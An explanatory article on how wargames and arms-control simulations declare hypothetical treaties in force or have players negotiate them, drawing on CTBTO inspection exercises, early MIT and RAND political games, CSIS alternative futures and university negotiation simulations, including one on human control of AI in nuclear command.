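# Stipulated Hypothetical Agreements in Wargames and Simulations of Arms Control

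## What it means to declare an agreement in force inside an exercise

A stipulated agreement is one that the organisers of a wargame or exercise declare to exist, without the players having negotiated it. Designers often use such agreements in arms control because many of the questions they want to study, such as how an inspection would run or how two rivals would behave in a crisis while limits bind them both, depend on a treaty that does not exist. They write the treaty into the opening situation and ask the players to accept it.

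The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna ran a large exercise, which ended in the Namibian desert in November 2026, on the assumption that the test-ban treaty was in force. Some 250 experts from more than 60 countries searched for traces of a fictional nuclear explosion. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, described the set-up to the Russian journalist Черненко in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. An international group wrote the scenario and planted physical evidence on the ground. One team then played the inspectors, others played the state under inspection, and others played the governments that had requested the inspection. Real on-site inspections will become available only once the treaty enters into force (CTBTO, 2025), which has been pending since 1996.

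### The parts of an exercise

A wargame is an exercise in which people take the roles of opposing decision-makers and their choices change what happens next. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires that players make decisions under some kind of friction, usually from an opponent, and then live with the consequences. A tabletop exercise is looser. Players sit together and talk through their response to a described situation while a facilitator steers them from issue to issue. *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook*, which Markley (2015) edited for the US Army War College, counts the tabletop exercise as one type of wargame, but it need not include anything that resists the players' choices. The Namibian event was a field exercise, in which people physically carry out a procedure. NATO Allied Command Transformation distinguishes exercises from wargames because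 exercise participants mostly show how well they follow a plan, whereas wargame players are free to do something nobody planned.

The control team consists of the organisers who write the situation, rule on what each move achieves and answer players' questions. It may also change the situation halfway through by introducing new information, called an inject. The scenario is the account of the situation that players receive and agree to accept. It typically gives the date, the geography, what each player controls and the events that led to the crisis. A stipulated agreement usually appears among those events, sometimes as a single sentence.

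A single sentence declaring an agreement in force leaves out most of what a treaty contains. New START, the last treaty to cap US and Russian nuclear arsenals, contained definitions, counting rules, data exchanges, inspections and a joint commission for settling disputes (Bunn, 2026, *New START Expired*). Players get far less detail. The materials they receive before play are meant to give everyone the same starting point, and NATO Allied Command Transformation warns designers to assume that players will not read a dense packet. It recommends maps, mock newscasts and short reference cards. The control team therefore has to make up whatever these materials omit. If a player asks in the middle of a crisis how much notice a state must give before it withdraws, the control team has to invent a withdrawal clause on the spot, and the outcome of the game may depend on it.

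The scenario also has to be believable enough to play. Markley asks for a plausible description that lets players "suspend their disbelief". This is harder when the treaty is between two governments that are deeply hostile to each other, and some players argue that the scenario could never happen instead of acting within it.

### Four things a designer can fix

When designers stipulate that an agreement exists, they often bring up to three other, less obvious assumptions into the game, each in a different way.

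- That an agreement exists. This goes into the scenario, as history.
- That the parties want one. This goes into the players' goals. NATO Allied Command Transformation tells designers to hand players their goals unless the game is meant to find out what goals they would form by themselves. A team whose card reads "obtain a cap on the rival's programme" has had its appetite for a deal supplied.
- That the parties comply. If the control team plays the rival state, it can settle in advance whether the rival cheats. If other players run that state, the designer must either forbid cheating or let them try it.
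- That compliance can be verified, verification being the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. The control team fixes this whenever it rules on what an inspection found. There are really two assumptions here, since inspectors may have the right to enter a site and still lack instruments that would catch a violation.

A game can fix any of these and leave the rest open. The Arms Control Association's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14) in Jordan* describes a CTBTO exercise in which inspectors had to find evidence to confirm or refute a charge that a fictional country, "Maridia", had conducted a nuclear test. The organisers fixed the treaty and the right to inspect, but left the inspectors to determine whether Maridia had complied. Much of the purpose was to test whether the inspection methods were good enough to do this. Whether Maridia had ever wanted the treaty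 was irrelevant to the exercise. Britain and Norway made a similar choice when they rehearsed warhead inspections under an invented treaty.

A designer interested in bargaining would do nearly the reverse, giving each side reasons to want a limit and letting the players decide whether to agree to one. A designer who wants to know whether arms limits calm a crisis over something else, such as a border clash, might fix all four so that players don't spend time wondering whether the other side is cheating.

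### Signed, in force, expired, non-binding

A real agreement can have legal statuses other than "exists" and "does not exist", and scenario writers who use the legal terms don't always keep the distinctions between them.

A state that signs a treaty endorses the text, but under most arms control treaties it takes on the full obligations only after it ratifies (confirms its consent, usually with its legislature's approval) and enough other states have ratified too. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, is the standard example of a treaty that has been signed but is not in force. It has 188 signatories, and Floyd argues in Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) that by signing they accepted the treaty's object and purpose, which is an end to testing. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states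 have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia ratified and then revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 raised the number of parties to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but it did not bring entry into force any closer because Tonga is not one of the 44.

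A treaty is in force once its legal obligations have begun to apply, and it can remain in force after most of its verification has stopped. New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the caps, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts. Russia also halted the data exchanges. Both governments continued to say that they kept to the limits, Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported. So for three years the treaty was in force with almost no verification under it. A scenario set in 2024 that said only "New START is in force" would have been accurate but would have omitted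 the lack of verification, which players most needed to know about.

New START and its limits expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to stay within the central limits for one more year if Washington did the same, without inspections or data exchange. According to Bunn, the United States never formally replied, and it has since said that restraint between the two countries alone is no longer possible. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those six months have passed, and there was still no agreed successor when the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

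The "Declaration toward Peace" those leaders issued in Shenzhen was a non-binding agreement, meaning a political commitment between states that creates no legal duty. In it, they affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, as Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) reported. The declaration set no deadline or format for talks and committed nobody to a new treaty, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* noted.

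Strictly speaking, the term "in force" does not apply to the Shenzhen declaration, because the declaration creates no legal obligations. Its central sentence comes from a joint statement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985, and nobody could name the day that earlier promise lapsed, if it did. Scenario writers still want to include non-binding accords in games, and they tend to describe them as "in force". The phrase can mean at least three things. It can mean that the leaders announced the accord and none of them has renounced it, that the parties are keeping to it, or that each government has turned the promise into domestic orders and regulations, so that its officials and companies would have to break those rules to breach the accord.

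An exercise plays out differently depending on whether teams treat the agreement as newly announced or as an established practice. If two teams read it differently, they will disagree about whether a given move is a violation, and the control team may report the dispute as an insight about rivalry when a careless briefing card caused it. Real governments misread one another in this way, so a designer might want the ambiguity, but it should be deliberate.

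Making an agreement binding also doesn't guarantee that states will keep to it. Bunn calls the advantages of treaties real but not overwhelming. Treaties tend to be more specific than political commitments and to survive changes of government better, but states still withdraw from or violate them when they decide that an accord no longer serves them. The Reagan administration dropped SALT II, a strategic arms treaty that the United States had signed but never ratified, and kept the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which was binding. The second Bush administration later abandoned the ABM Treaty. Telling players that an agreement is binding makes leaving it a more serious step, but whether they stay in is a separate stipulation, the third of the four above.

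### One game in three versions

In an invented example, two rival states, Alvia and Berland, are both building advanced AI. Alvia's intelligence service notices that a new data centre in Berland is drawing an enormous amount of power, and concludes that Berland has begun a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) several times larger than any before it. Berland's government says that the machines are forecasting the weather. Alvia's team has one simulated week to respond. It can protest, ask for access, impose sanctions, start a giant run of its own, or try to sabotage the data centre. The game has three versions, which differ only in one paragraph of the scenario.

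In the declared version, that paragraph announces that a compute limit, a ceiling on the computing power used to train or run AI systems, has been in force between the two states for two years. Researchers have seriously proposed such limits. This one caps any single training run and lets either state demand an inspection within ten days. This version can show how the teams act under the limit, such as whether Alvia asks for inspectors before it tries sabotage, whether Berland lets them in, and which missing clause the two sides end up fighting over. Anything it shows is a conditional finding, a result that holds only if the stipulated premise holds. "Under a limit with inspections, Alvia's teams asked to inspect first" could be a valid finding, but it would not show how Alvia and Berland came to have a limit.

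In the negotiated version, the same text is a draft, and the news about the data centre breaks while the two delegations are discussing it. The players themselves reach an agreement or fail to, and the designer learns which terms each side insists on, what it trades away, and what makes it walk out. The results depend heavily on the goals on the players' cards. If both cards list a limit as the government's goal, the designer has stipulated the wish for an agreement, and a high rate of agreement mostly reflects the cards. Negotiation also takes time, and a team that spends its day defining a training run never gets as far as an inspection.

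The no-limit version mentions no ceiling and no talks, so it shows how the crisis runs when neither state has promised anything. It is mainly useful as a baseline, because comparing it with the declared version is the only way to tell whether the limit changed the players' behaviour or whether Alvia's teams would have asked to see the data centre anyway. Playing each version once is not enough. NATO Allied Command Transformation cautions that no two wargames come out exactly alike, because people make the decisions, and a cautious general on Alvia's team could easily affect the outcome more than the treaty does.

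Suppose Berland's players admit the inspectors every time the declared version runs. Someone preparing for real talks with a country like Berland would want to know whether that result is encouraging. This is a question of external validity, the degree to which what happens in a game tells us what would happen outside it, and practitioners have good reasons to answer it differently. Governments are more likely to sign agreements they expect to be able to live with, so negotiators should learn something about which terms to seek by watching which clauses players rely on or resent. But the obstacles to reaching an agreement are very often the whole problem. Washington wants China in the next nuclear treaty, Beijing refuses to limit an arsenal it is still building, and Moscow says that if China joins, Britain and France must too. A scenario that begins with the three-power treaty already in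 force assumes away all of these objections.

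## The case for declaring the agreement and moving on

Designers who open a game with such a treaty in force know that they are skipping the objections. They do so because a negotiation takes years and an exercise takes hours or days. If players spend the first day of a two-day game on whether Beijing would ever sign, they learn little, since Beijing's reasons for refusing are public and most players already know them. It is much harder to guess what would happen after signature, such as whether a government that suspects cheating would call for an inspection or go around the treaty, and who inside that government would argue for each option. Players can explore these questions only if the game starts with a treaty.

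*The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes a three-and-a-half-day crisis game that Bloomfield ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The teams had four periods in which to move, each about a third of a day long, and needed roughly two of them to respond actively to anything new that the umpires introduced. The players, mostly distinguished diplomats and scholars, agreed almost unanimously that people like them would not attend for longer than three days and part of a fourth. On that schedule, a treaty that the umpires announce at the start begins to affect play around the halfway point, and one that the teams had to negotiate first would probably never affect it.

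In *Conversations with Wargamers* (Perla and Markowitz 2009), Mark Herman, a game designer at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, called managing time the main technical difficulty in games that mix levels of decision, because troops in contact decide in seconds while a national strategy may take months to show results. In the Army and Air Force games he had seen, senior officials met first to set the aims and the rules of engagement, and players in the later game had to follow those rules unless they were granted relief. For the later players, the rules worked much like a stipulated agreement, with the advantage that real people had argued over them.

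In almost every wargame, players also accept premises they cannot check. In the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, a game about Taiwan set in 2026, players act as deputy cabinet officials and advise the president on whether to switch on a new AI-enabled defence system for an American carrier group. The designers declare that the system has passed all its tests and raises combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 per cent when it runs without human control. Real officials could argue about those figures for months. The players' job is to decide whether to let the system fire, so the designers settled the technical questions beforehand.

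Declaring that a treaty works is harder to justify than declaring how well a weapon performs, however. Players can't make a radar work better by deciding to, but whether a treaty works depends on what the teams do under it, so a designer who declares that it works has made some of the teams' decisions for them.

### From acted diplomacy to strategic choices

Players acted out plenty of diplomacy in early American political games, which came out of the RAND Corporation. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes a disagreement there in the 1950s between mathematicians and social scientists over whether international politics was a science that could be predicted with numbers or an art that required judgement. MIT took up the social scientists' kind of game, in which people play governments and umpires rule on their moves. MIT Political Science's *Reviving war-game scholarship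 at MIT* cites a history of the subject by Reid Pauly, who credits the university's Center for International Studies with a pioneering role in American wargaming.

MIT's first game for professionals, in 1958, had ten teams and dealt with a crisis over a coup in Poland. Bloomfield (1959) recalled in *Political Gaming* that foreign ministers walked in and out of one another's offices and conducted several negotiations at once. MIT's student games about Berlin centred on foreign ministers' meetings, which he called "rather interminable".

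He planned the second professional game, in 1960, with Harvard's Center for International Affairs, where the economist Thomas Schelling was working on bargaining and deterrence. This time there were only two teams, American and Soviet, and they never met. They responded to a revolt in an underdeveloped country by submitting written moves to the umpires, who combined them with events of their own and sent back a new situation. The organisers cut minor moves wherever they could so that the teams would concentrate on fundamental choices. The scenario still included diplomacy, but the control team decided its results. If the crisis went to the United Nations, for example, a consultant and the game director stipulated what the UN did.

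Of the 14 players who commented on the separate move periods, 12 called them constructive. Half the players thought the research would improve if teams stipulated more reactions and acted out fewer, while the other half feared that this would stop the chain reaction that keeps a game going by itself. Bloomfield judged that he was already close to the limit of streamlining. He thought the greatest loss from going further would be the misunderstandings between teams, which were among the game's most intriguing results. Such misunderstandings matter in arms control, where one side often reads a clause honestly in a way that the other side considers a violation.

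The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran games of the same free-form kind for officials from the White House, the State Department and the armed services. *Scenario Designs* (deLeon 1973), a RAND report for the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, quotes a Joint War Games Agency officer on their purpose. The games gave officials practice in communicating under crisis conditions and a feel for bargaining, and were not intended to predict anything.

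### Writing the premise

deLeon's advice on writing scenarios carries over to treaties with little change. The designer begins with the purpose, which settles what the scenario must contain and what it can leave out. Then comes the date, and here his own example concerns disarmament. Almost nobody in 1973 could imagine the United States or the Soviet Union disarming unilaterally within three years, so a designer who wanted to study how a disarmed superpower would rearm had to place the game in a distant future, "perhaps Elysian". Distance has costs too. Players struggle to imagine a remote world consistently, and officials lose interest in results that they cannot use. If the date is too near, the newspapers overtake the game, as sometimes happened in RAND's first attempts.

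The backstory has to explain anything that would puzzle an informed reader. deLeon wants major political reversals chronicled carefully, especially those affecting a country that one of the teams will play. A scenario in which China has joined a nuclear treaty therefore needs a reason for the change, perhaps a near-collision at sea that frightened all three governments.

For the 1960 game, a graduate student spent five weeks on the background papers, which included fact sheets on the treaties covering the region and ten pages on the state of the world a year ahead. Bloomfield sent the papers out a week early and held back only the crisis, which he revealed on the opening morning so that it would come as a shock. Players should also learn of a fictional treaty before the crisis, because governments know their treaties before a crisis begins.

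How much of the treaty's text to supply depends partly on the players' experience. deLeon found that experienced professionals could fill in a vague scenario from their own knowledge, while students needed more written detail. Relying on players' knowledge is riskier with a treaty, because two experts may fill the same gap differently. If the withdrawal clause is missing, one may assume three months' notice, as in New START, and the other six, as in the ABM Treaty. A single page with the limits, inspection rights and withdrawal clause would prevent most of these conflicting assumptions.

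The designer also decides how far into the crisis to begin. In what deLeon calls a "scenario goad", the backstory puts the teams so far into the crisis that they have to act. Under a declared treaty, for example, guards at a missile base might already have turned inspectors away. But this removes earlier decisions, such as whether to send for inspectors at all, that the designer may have wanted to watch. With a "control goad", play begins at the first sign of trouble and the control team keeps up the pressure, but players then tend to see the control team as their real opponent.

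Some designers also give players a list of possible actions. deLeon warned that such a list can steer players towards some options and discourage them from inventing others. Putting "request an inspection" at the top, for example, could lead players to request more inspections.

### When players dispute the premise

The Hoover organisers addressed players' disbelief before play began, through a code of conduct that asks them to respect the structure and rules of the game, even if parts of it seem "counterintuitive or unrealistic at times". The same rule would cover a treaty that no government currently wants.

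Players don't always accept the scenario they are given. deLeon remarked that it was not uncommon for a team to refuse to play until somebody rewrote it. Well-informed players are the most likely to reject a scenario, because they know what is wrong with it.

When a player objects that Russia would never have signed, the control team can answer from the backstory, which is one reason to write a good one. It can also save the objection for the discussion after the game, which practically everyone who had tried these early games considered the most valuable part. Or it can borrow the procedure from the Army and Air Force games and let the player's team apply for relief from a particular clause, which turns the objection into a move that the other side can react to.

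Umpires can also intervene more bluntly. In a 1960 game, both teams kept avoiding the military confrontation that the organisers wanted to study. The umpires jumped thirty days ahead overnight and told each team that its position would erode unacceptably unless it at least considered sending troops. This returned the game to its intended question. Some players welcomed the jump, others said that it spoiled the sense of reality, and one umpire maintained that he had only sped up what would have happened anyway. Similarly, if teams under a declared treaty drift back into arguing about whether to have one, the control team can announce that inspectors will arrive the next day.

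deLeon had a story for people who throw out scenarios as unrealistic. William Jones, a colleague at RAND, told him that in 1961 somebody proposed two subjects for Joint War Games Agency games, a war between China and India and Soviet missiles in Cuba. Both proposals were turned down as too unrealistic, and both events happened the next year. It is a good story, although nobody seems to have kept a list of the rejected scenarios that never came true, and that list is presumably longer.

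deLeon suggested using the players' acceptance of a scenario as a working test of its credibility, and he allowed implausible elements only where the research objectives demanded them. That exception covers a treaty that the research question can't do without, but not one that the designer adds to make a favoured policy look good. He pointed out that a game director who writes the scenario, chooses the criteria and runs the control team could easily produce whatever result he wanted.

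### Several declared futures

Players have less reason to argue about realism when the exercise doesn't depend on one picture of the future. Analysts who use the alternative-futures method pick two important uncertain factors, give each two possible outcomes, and write a future for each of the four combinations. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, applies this method to the Atlantic alliance, using American influence and European unity as the two factors.

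In *Game On*, Williams (2025) and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used the method to ask what arms control with Russia might look like after the war in Ukraine. They built four futures for 2027 by varying the unity of NATO and the strength of cooperation among its adversaries, then added two "black swans", events that would upset all four. In discussions rather than wargames, American and European experts took each future as given and worked out what each side would want, what might lead Russia to negotiate and which agreements could follow. In most of the futures, the stipulated agreement was the settlement of the war, and arms control was the open question.

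| Future | What the participants were told about the war | What they thought arms control could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc competition | Russia keeps the land it held in December 2024, and Ukraine gives up joining NATO in return for security assurances | Savings for both sides, though Russia would use any deal to buy time |
| Strategic disadvantage | Ukraine cedes Crimea, the Donbas and much of three other regions, without formal guarantees | A time-limited extension of New START's limits, or a mostly symbolic deal |
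| Strategic advantage | Russia gives up most of what it took after February 2022 outside the Donbas, and Ukraine gets strong guarantees | The best prospects, including limits on tactical nuclear weapons |
| Disordered competition | A settlement holds for a year, then Russia invades again and the front stalls | Crisis communication and little else |
| Change of leadership in Moscow | Front lines are frozen, then Putin dies in 2027 | Probably only symbolic agreements in the short term |
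| Nuclear use | Russia uses a nuclear weapon in 2026 and pays only a passing price | Mixed, depending on how other countries respond |

Peace in Ukraine did not lead easily back to traditional arms control in any of the six. The experts expected competition with Russia to continue and saw very little room for treaties while Washington and Moscow disagreed about which other countries must join. Williams therefore favoured agreements with time limits. Her first recommendation was that the United States and Russia observe New START's central limits, without inspections, for up to three years after the treaty expired.

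The best argument for the method is that a conclusion reached under all six premises should depend less on any one of them. But some of the conclusions were already in the text the experts received. Williams calls it surprising that a new leader in Moscow did not improve the prospects for arms control. In that scenario, however, no reformer reaches the final round of voting and a pro-war hardliner wins. She concludes from the nuclear-use scenario that the world would fail to hold Russia to account in the long run, and that scenario already included most countries soon resuming normal relations with Moscow.

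The strategic-advantage future is better evidence, because many participants doubted that Russia would give up its territorial ambitions even though the text describes it as weak, short of allies and no longer attacking anyone. Still, some of this agreement may come from who took part. Russia Matters' *Scenarios for the Future of US-Russia Strategic Stability and Arms Control* (2025) reports that American and Russian experts in a separate dialogue agreed that relations over the next five to ten years could range from the brink of a direct clash to a stability that would make conflict a remote prospect.

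### Accepting a premise for argument's sake

Defenders of stipulation say that players accept a treaty only provisionally, as a mathematician assumes something to see what follows, and that the assumption does not change what they consider reasonable. There is little evidence for this. For *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) received replies from 82 of the 148 people who had played in MIT's nine games since 1958. About a fifth complained that it was hard to grasp a scenario set several years ahead, with several critical new assumptions in an otherwise unchanged world. Players tended to fall back on their own assumptions about the present, because the new ones were uncomfortable and no scenario could spell out everything they implied. Players given a declared treaty may well observe it but otherwise behave like today's hostile governments,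 although governments that had agreed on a treaty would probably have changed in other ways too.

Barringer and Whaley also tested whether playing through a crisis narrows people's ideas about what could happen. They took 14 questions from earlier games, asked respondents to choose the likeliest American policy or outcome in each, and compared players of the relevant game with the other respondents. They found no significant differences. This is mildly encouraging for the defenders, but with so few respondents spread over eight games, each comparison probably rested on about ten players, too few to reveal anything but a large effect. The test also measured what people believed afterwards, in some cases years later, and not what they found reasonable during play.

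A declared treaty almost certainly shapes what seems reasonable to players. Asking to look inside a rival's missile silo would be an extraordinary demand without a treaty, but under one it is the moderate option, and a player who prefers sabotage has to explain why the team shouldn't ask for inspectors first. A defender can fairly answer that real treaties affect governments in the same way, and that producing this effect is the purpose of the game. That seems right, as long as nobody reads the result as evidence that players favour inspections in general, and players remain free to break the treaty. Bloomfield warned in 1959 that organisers who rig a game to rule out military action impose an artificial inhibition that can destroy its main value. Experimental wargames, which repeat one game with a single feature changed, could measure how strongly the treaty affects players.

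Most defenders therefore claim only a conditional finding. The RAND researchers who ran the first political games did not expect to forecast events with any confidence. The MIT players seem to have felt the same, since on a scale from 0 to 6 they rated games 4.2 for discovering policy alternatives that nobody had anticipated and 3.4 for determining how other countries would probably react. The thesis *Beyond the Black Box* (1987) treats wargames as "synthetic history", which analysts should interpret the way historians interpret events.

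People who cite the result can easily lose sight of the condition. deLeon's example is Richard Brody's simulation of the spread of nuclear weapons, in which several countries acquired the bomb simultaneously. Many scholars cited it to illustrate the dangers of proliferation but overlooked this premise, although in reality countries had acquired the bomb one at a time. Brody later told deLeon that the literature of the period had not distinguished between simultaneous and gradual acquisition. Because the person who writes a premise may not know which part of it will matter, anyone who reports what players did under a declared treaty should publish the full scenario alongside the result.

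## The case for making players negotiate the agreement

Designers who make players negotiate the treaty argue that declaring one skips a step at which diplomacy often fails. *Implementing the Chairman's Guidance on Experiential Learning in PME Classrooms* (Anderson and Price, 2024), an article on teaching at American military colleges, cites a count by the political scientist Paul Poast. He found that over 40 per cent of alliance negotiations involving European states between 1815 and 1945 ended without an agreement. Those governments were at least considering fighting on the same side, and rivals bargaining over their own weapons presumably find it no easier to agree.

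Bargaining also decides what a treaty contains. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). The treaty that took effect in 1963 therefore covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and each side checked compliance using its own intelligence sensors. If a wargame in 1962 had opened with a complete ban in force, its briefing papers would have given some number of inspections, and the players would have had no reason to notice that this number was the main obstacle to agreement.

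Much of the difficulty of arms control lies in details like that one, in the instructions delegations bring from home, and in the exact wording. If the control team writes the treaty, players don't encounter any of this. Several recent nuclear exercises have therefore had players negotiate.

### Instructions from home

On 27 April 2026 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington ran a new simulation for students from American University. Its senior policy director describes the simulation in Erath (2026), *Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation*. Five teams played the nuclear-weapon states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They had two and a half hours to finish a fictional treaty on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems. The treaty's core provisions required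 that humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Each team received the draft treaty and a summary of its national position, including the outcomes it wanted and its redlines. The delegations met separately, took instructions from their "national authorities" and then came together. They spent most of the first joint session reading out positions. Bargaining started after they consulted their national authorities again, and time ran out before they finished the treaty. Most participants thought they would probably have failed even with more time.

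All five governments agreed from the start that a human should stay in control. Several participants said that a treaty would have been relatively easy if their governments had stayed out of it, and for several delegations the hardest negotiation was with their own government. For example, the American team's instructions said that Congress would expect robust verification but that American companies would need protection from foreign inspectors. Because a treaty normally binds its parties equally, the team had to demand access to other countries' systems while limiting access to its own.

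Each government can accept some range of deals, and talks succeed only where the ranges overlap. Mayhew and colleagues, who include former negotiators, call this the two-level nature of negotiation and note that a government is often as divided internally as it is from the other side. The players' instructions should therefore be treated as part of the data. If the Center's instructions left no overlap between the five positions, the failure reflects how the organisers wrote them. If they allowed a deal that the students missed, the failure is evidence about bargaining, or at least about what people can negotiate in an afternoon. Erath gives only parts of the instructions, such as China's wish to tie the treaty to pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, and these are too few to show which explanation is right.

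Ratification belongs in the data for the same reason. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have cut their strategic warheads further. Ratification trouble in both Moscow and Washington delayed it for years, and it never entered into force. Legislators also try to influence talks before there is anything to ratify. In November 2009, two weeks before the original START treaty expired, the Republican senator Jon Kyl begged the Obama administration not to negotiate against an artificial deadline. Kyl (2009) told the Senate that Moscow apparently believed the president would be embarrassed to collect his Nobel Prize without a new treaty.

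Matthew Bunn made Senate ratification an obstacle in a classroom exercise for a week in October 2019. His brief, Harvard's *Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* (2019), reminds students playing American, Russian and Chinese officials that a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. Teams may therefore prefer an executive agreement or something less formal. If a team gives up a binding treaty to avoid the Senate, observers learn how ratification affects the kind of agreement that governments seek. They can't learn this from a scenario that opens with a treaty in force, because its designer has already chosen the kind of agreement.

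Designers also have to decide who plays the head of state. At Harvard, a student on the team does, while Stanford gives the part to faculty members and researchers. CISAC's *Bridging Divides* (2024) describes a simulated conference to review the NPT, at which students from 18 delegations first had to present their plans to these heads of state. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford class simulates the Iran nuclear deal* (2015), said that students in another simulation had to learn to reflect their country's opinion "as determined by the head of state".

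A person playing the president can object to something the written instructions don't cover. *How the World Works* (Stanford Magazine, 2017) describes a simulation in which a student on the Chinese side negotiates an end to a naval confrontation with the United States. His president, played by a professor, then recalls him to Beijing, furious at what he conceded, while the public riots. The drawback is that the outcome depends on how one professor plays the role.

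### Verification and wording

The Center's teams disagreed most about verification. The draft let each state choose from a list of ways to reassure the others. Some participants liked the flexibility, while others thought it left too much room for cheating. The disagreement is weak evidence that verification is the hard part of arms control, because the Center designed the simulation to resemble talks that run into trouble over verification and instructed the American team to insist on it.

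A compromise that emerged at the last minute would have required every state to use several means of verification, with some flexibility over which ones. It drew interest but no consensus. Erath, who suggested several compromises as chair, does not say who proposed this one.

The participants had not expected the chair to matter, but the chair concludes that talks benefit from a coordinator whose main concern is reaching agreement. That is plausible, though he was judging his own role, and the organisers had decided to include a chair. Bunn also had a faculty member chair the opening session as Secretary-General of the United Nations, but noted in the brief that the UN is rarely involved in such talks. The chair's conclusion probably applies better to large conferences than to talks between two or three nuclear powers.

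The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) tried a harder verification problem with more experienced people. It brought together 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers, from nuclear-armed and other states in every UN regional group, for three days of discussion and a tabletop exercise. The players negotiated how to verify nuclear warheads themselves. Past treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers and counted warheads only indirectly, so there was no existing text to copy. Mayhew and colleagues report that the participants ended up arguing about:

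- whether states should declare all their warheads at the outset, or only those that the treaty would limit;
- whether non-nuclear states should see the full contents of a "warhead passport", an electronic record that tracks each weapon through storage, transport and maintenance, or only scrambled data that would let them check a warhead's identity without learning its design;
- whether to dilute surplus weapons material so that it can no longer be used in a bomb, or merely to store it under guard;
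- whether two nuclear powers may verify each other privately, since countries that gave up nuclear weapons in reliance on others' promises would then have to take compliance on trust.

The players came close to solving one of the most sensitive problems, which was how to inspect weapons material without revealing anything about the bomb's design. The owner could change the material's form before the first inspection, and inspectors would then check its type and quantity through an agreed template procedure. On the treaty's scope, most players came to favour starting with a general framework and adding detail over time.

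A control team that declared a warhead treaty would have had to settle all of these points itself, and would probably have settled some without noticing. The players' disagreements showed which clauses a treaty would need, and this is the best argument for negotiation from any of the exercises.

Wording causes trouble of its own. The former negotiators involved in the Vienna project warned that the same word can mean different things to different delegations. They also described "constructive ambiguity", vague language that lets each side sign a text and read it in its own way. It can rescue a negotiation when the disputed point is secondary, and it can cause difficulties later. Even specialists slip. The Vienna report has SALT II entering into force in 1979 and, a few lines further on, never being ratified. (It never entered into force.)

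Yet these exercises are weakest on the wording of the agreement. The Center gave its students a draft. Bunn told his students not to write treaty language because they lacked the time, and asked instead for a framework covering limits, counting rules, verification, disputes and duration. The Vienna report describes proposals but does not record whether the players agreed on a text.

A 2009 course at the Monterey Institute in California is the better example of players drafting an agreement (Monterey Institute, *Institute Students Simulate U.S.-Russian Arms Control Negotiations*). Students spent a semester as the American and Russian delegations negotiating a successor to START, while the real delegations did the same. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian negotiator who later co-wrote the Vienna report, helped guide them. They produced a complete treaty and several memoranda of understanding, which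 Lewis (2009) pointed out to readers in *SMART*. The real negotiations began in April 2009 (Arms Control Association, *START Follow-On Treaty*, 2009), and New START was signed a year later. Players can therefore write treaty text, but they apparently need more than a week to do it.

### What the organisers still settle

All of these exercises contain stipulations, some of them large. The table sets out the four main ones.

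| Exercise | Players and time | What the organisers settle | What they leave to the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (Erath) | Students in five teams, two and a half hours | A draft treaty, the redlines and a shared wish to keep humans in control | The disputed clauses and whether to agree |
| Harvard | One class in two parallel negotiations, one week | That the three states meet without preconditions | What to limit, the legal form and whether China joins |
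| National Defense University (Anderson and Price) | One class in three teams, two sessions | Force numbers, counting rules, each team's priorities and, midway, the agenda | Opening proposals and the replies to them |
| VCDNP (Mayhew and colleagues) | 25 officials and experts, three days including discussion | That the talks concern warhead verification | How to verify and who may take part |

Bunn's brief is set on 1 February 2021, four days before New START was due to expire. He stipulates that China, Russia and the United States have agreed to meet, and acknowledges that this is a change for Beijing, which had refused formal arms talks. He also tells players to assume that each state will support an agreement that meets its objectives, which rules out a government that negotiates only to buy time. The Chinese team decides whether to accept any limit. Bunn reminds the team that Chinese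 commentators have asked whether the larger powers would come down to China's level or have China rise to theirs. If the team stays out, it has to respond to whatever Washington and Moscow sign and defend its absence to the world.

In the National Defense University design, the talks take place in 2030. Anderson and Price explain China's change of mind, as deLeon would have wanted, by supposing that Beijing has built more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and now feels able to negotiate as a peer. In the first session, the teams may not speak to one another. Each team works out its goals, sends the instructor its preferred agenda in a memorandum of at most three pages, and drafts three proposals of about 300 words.

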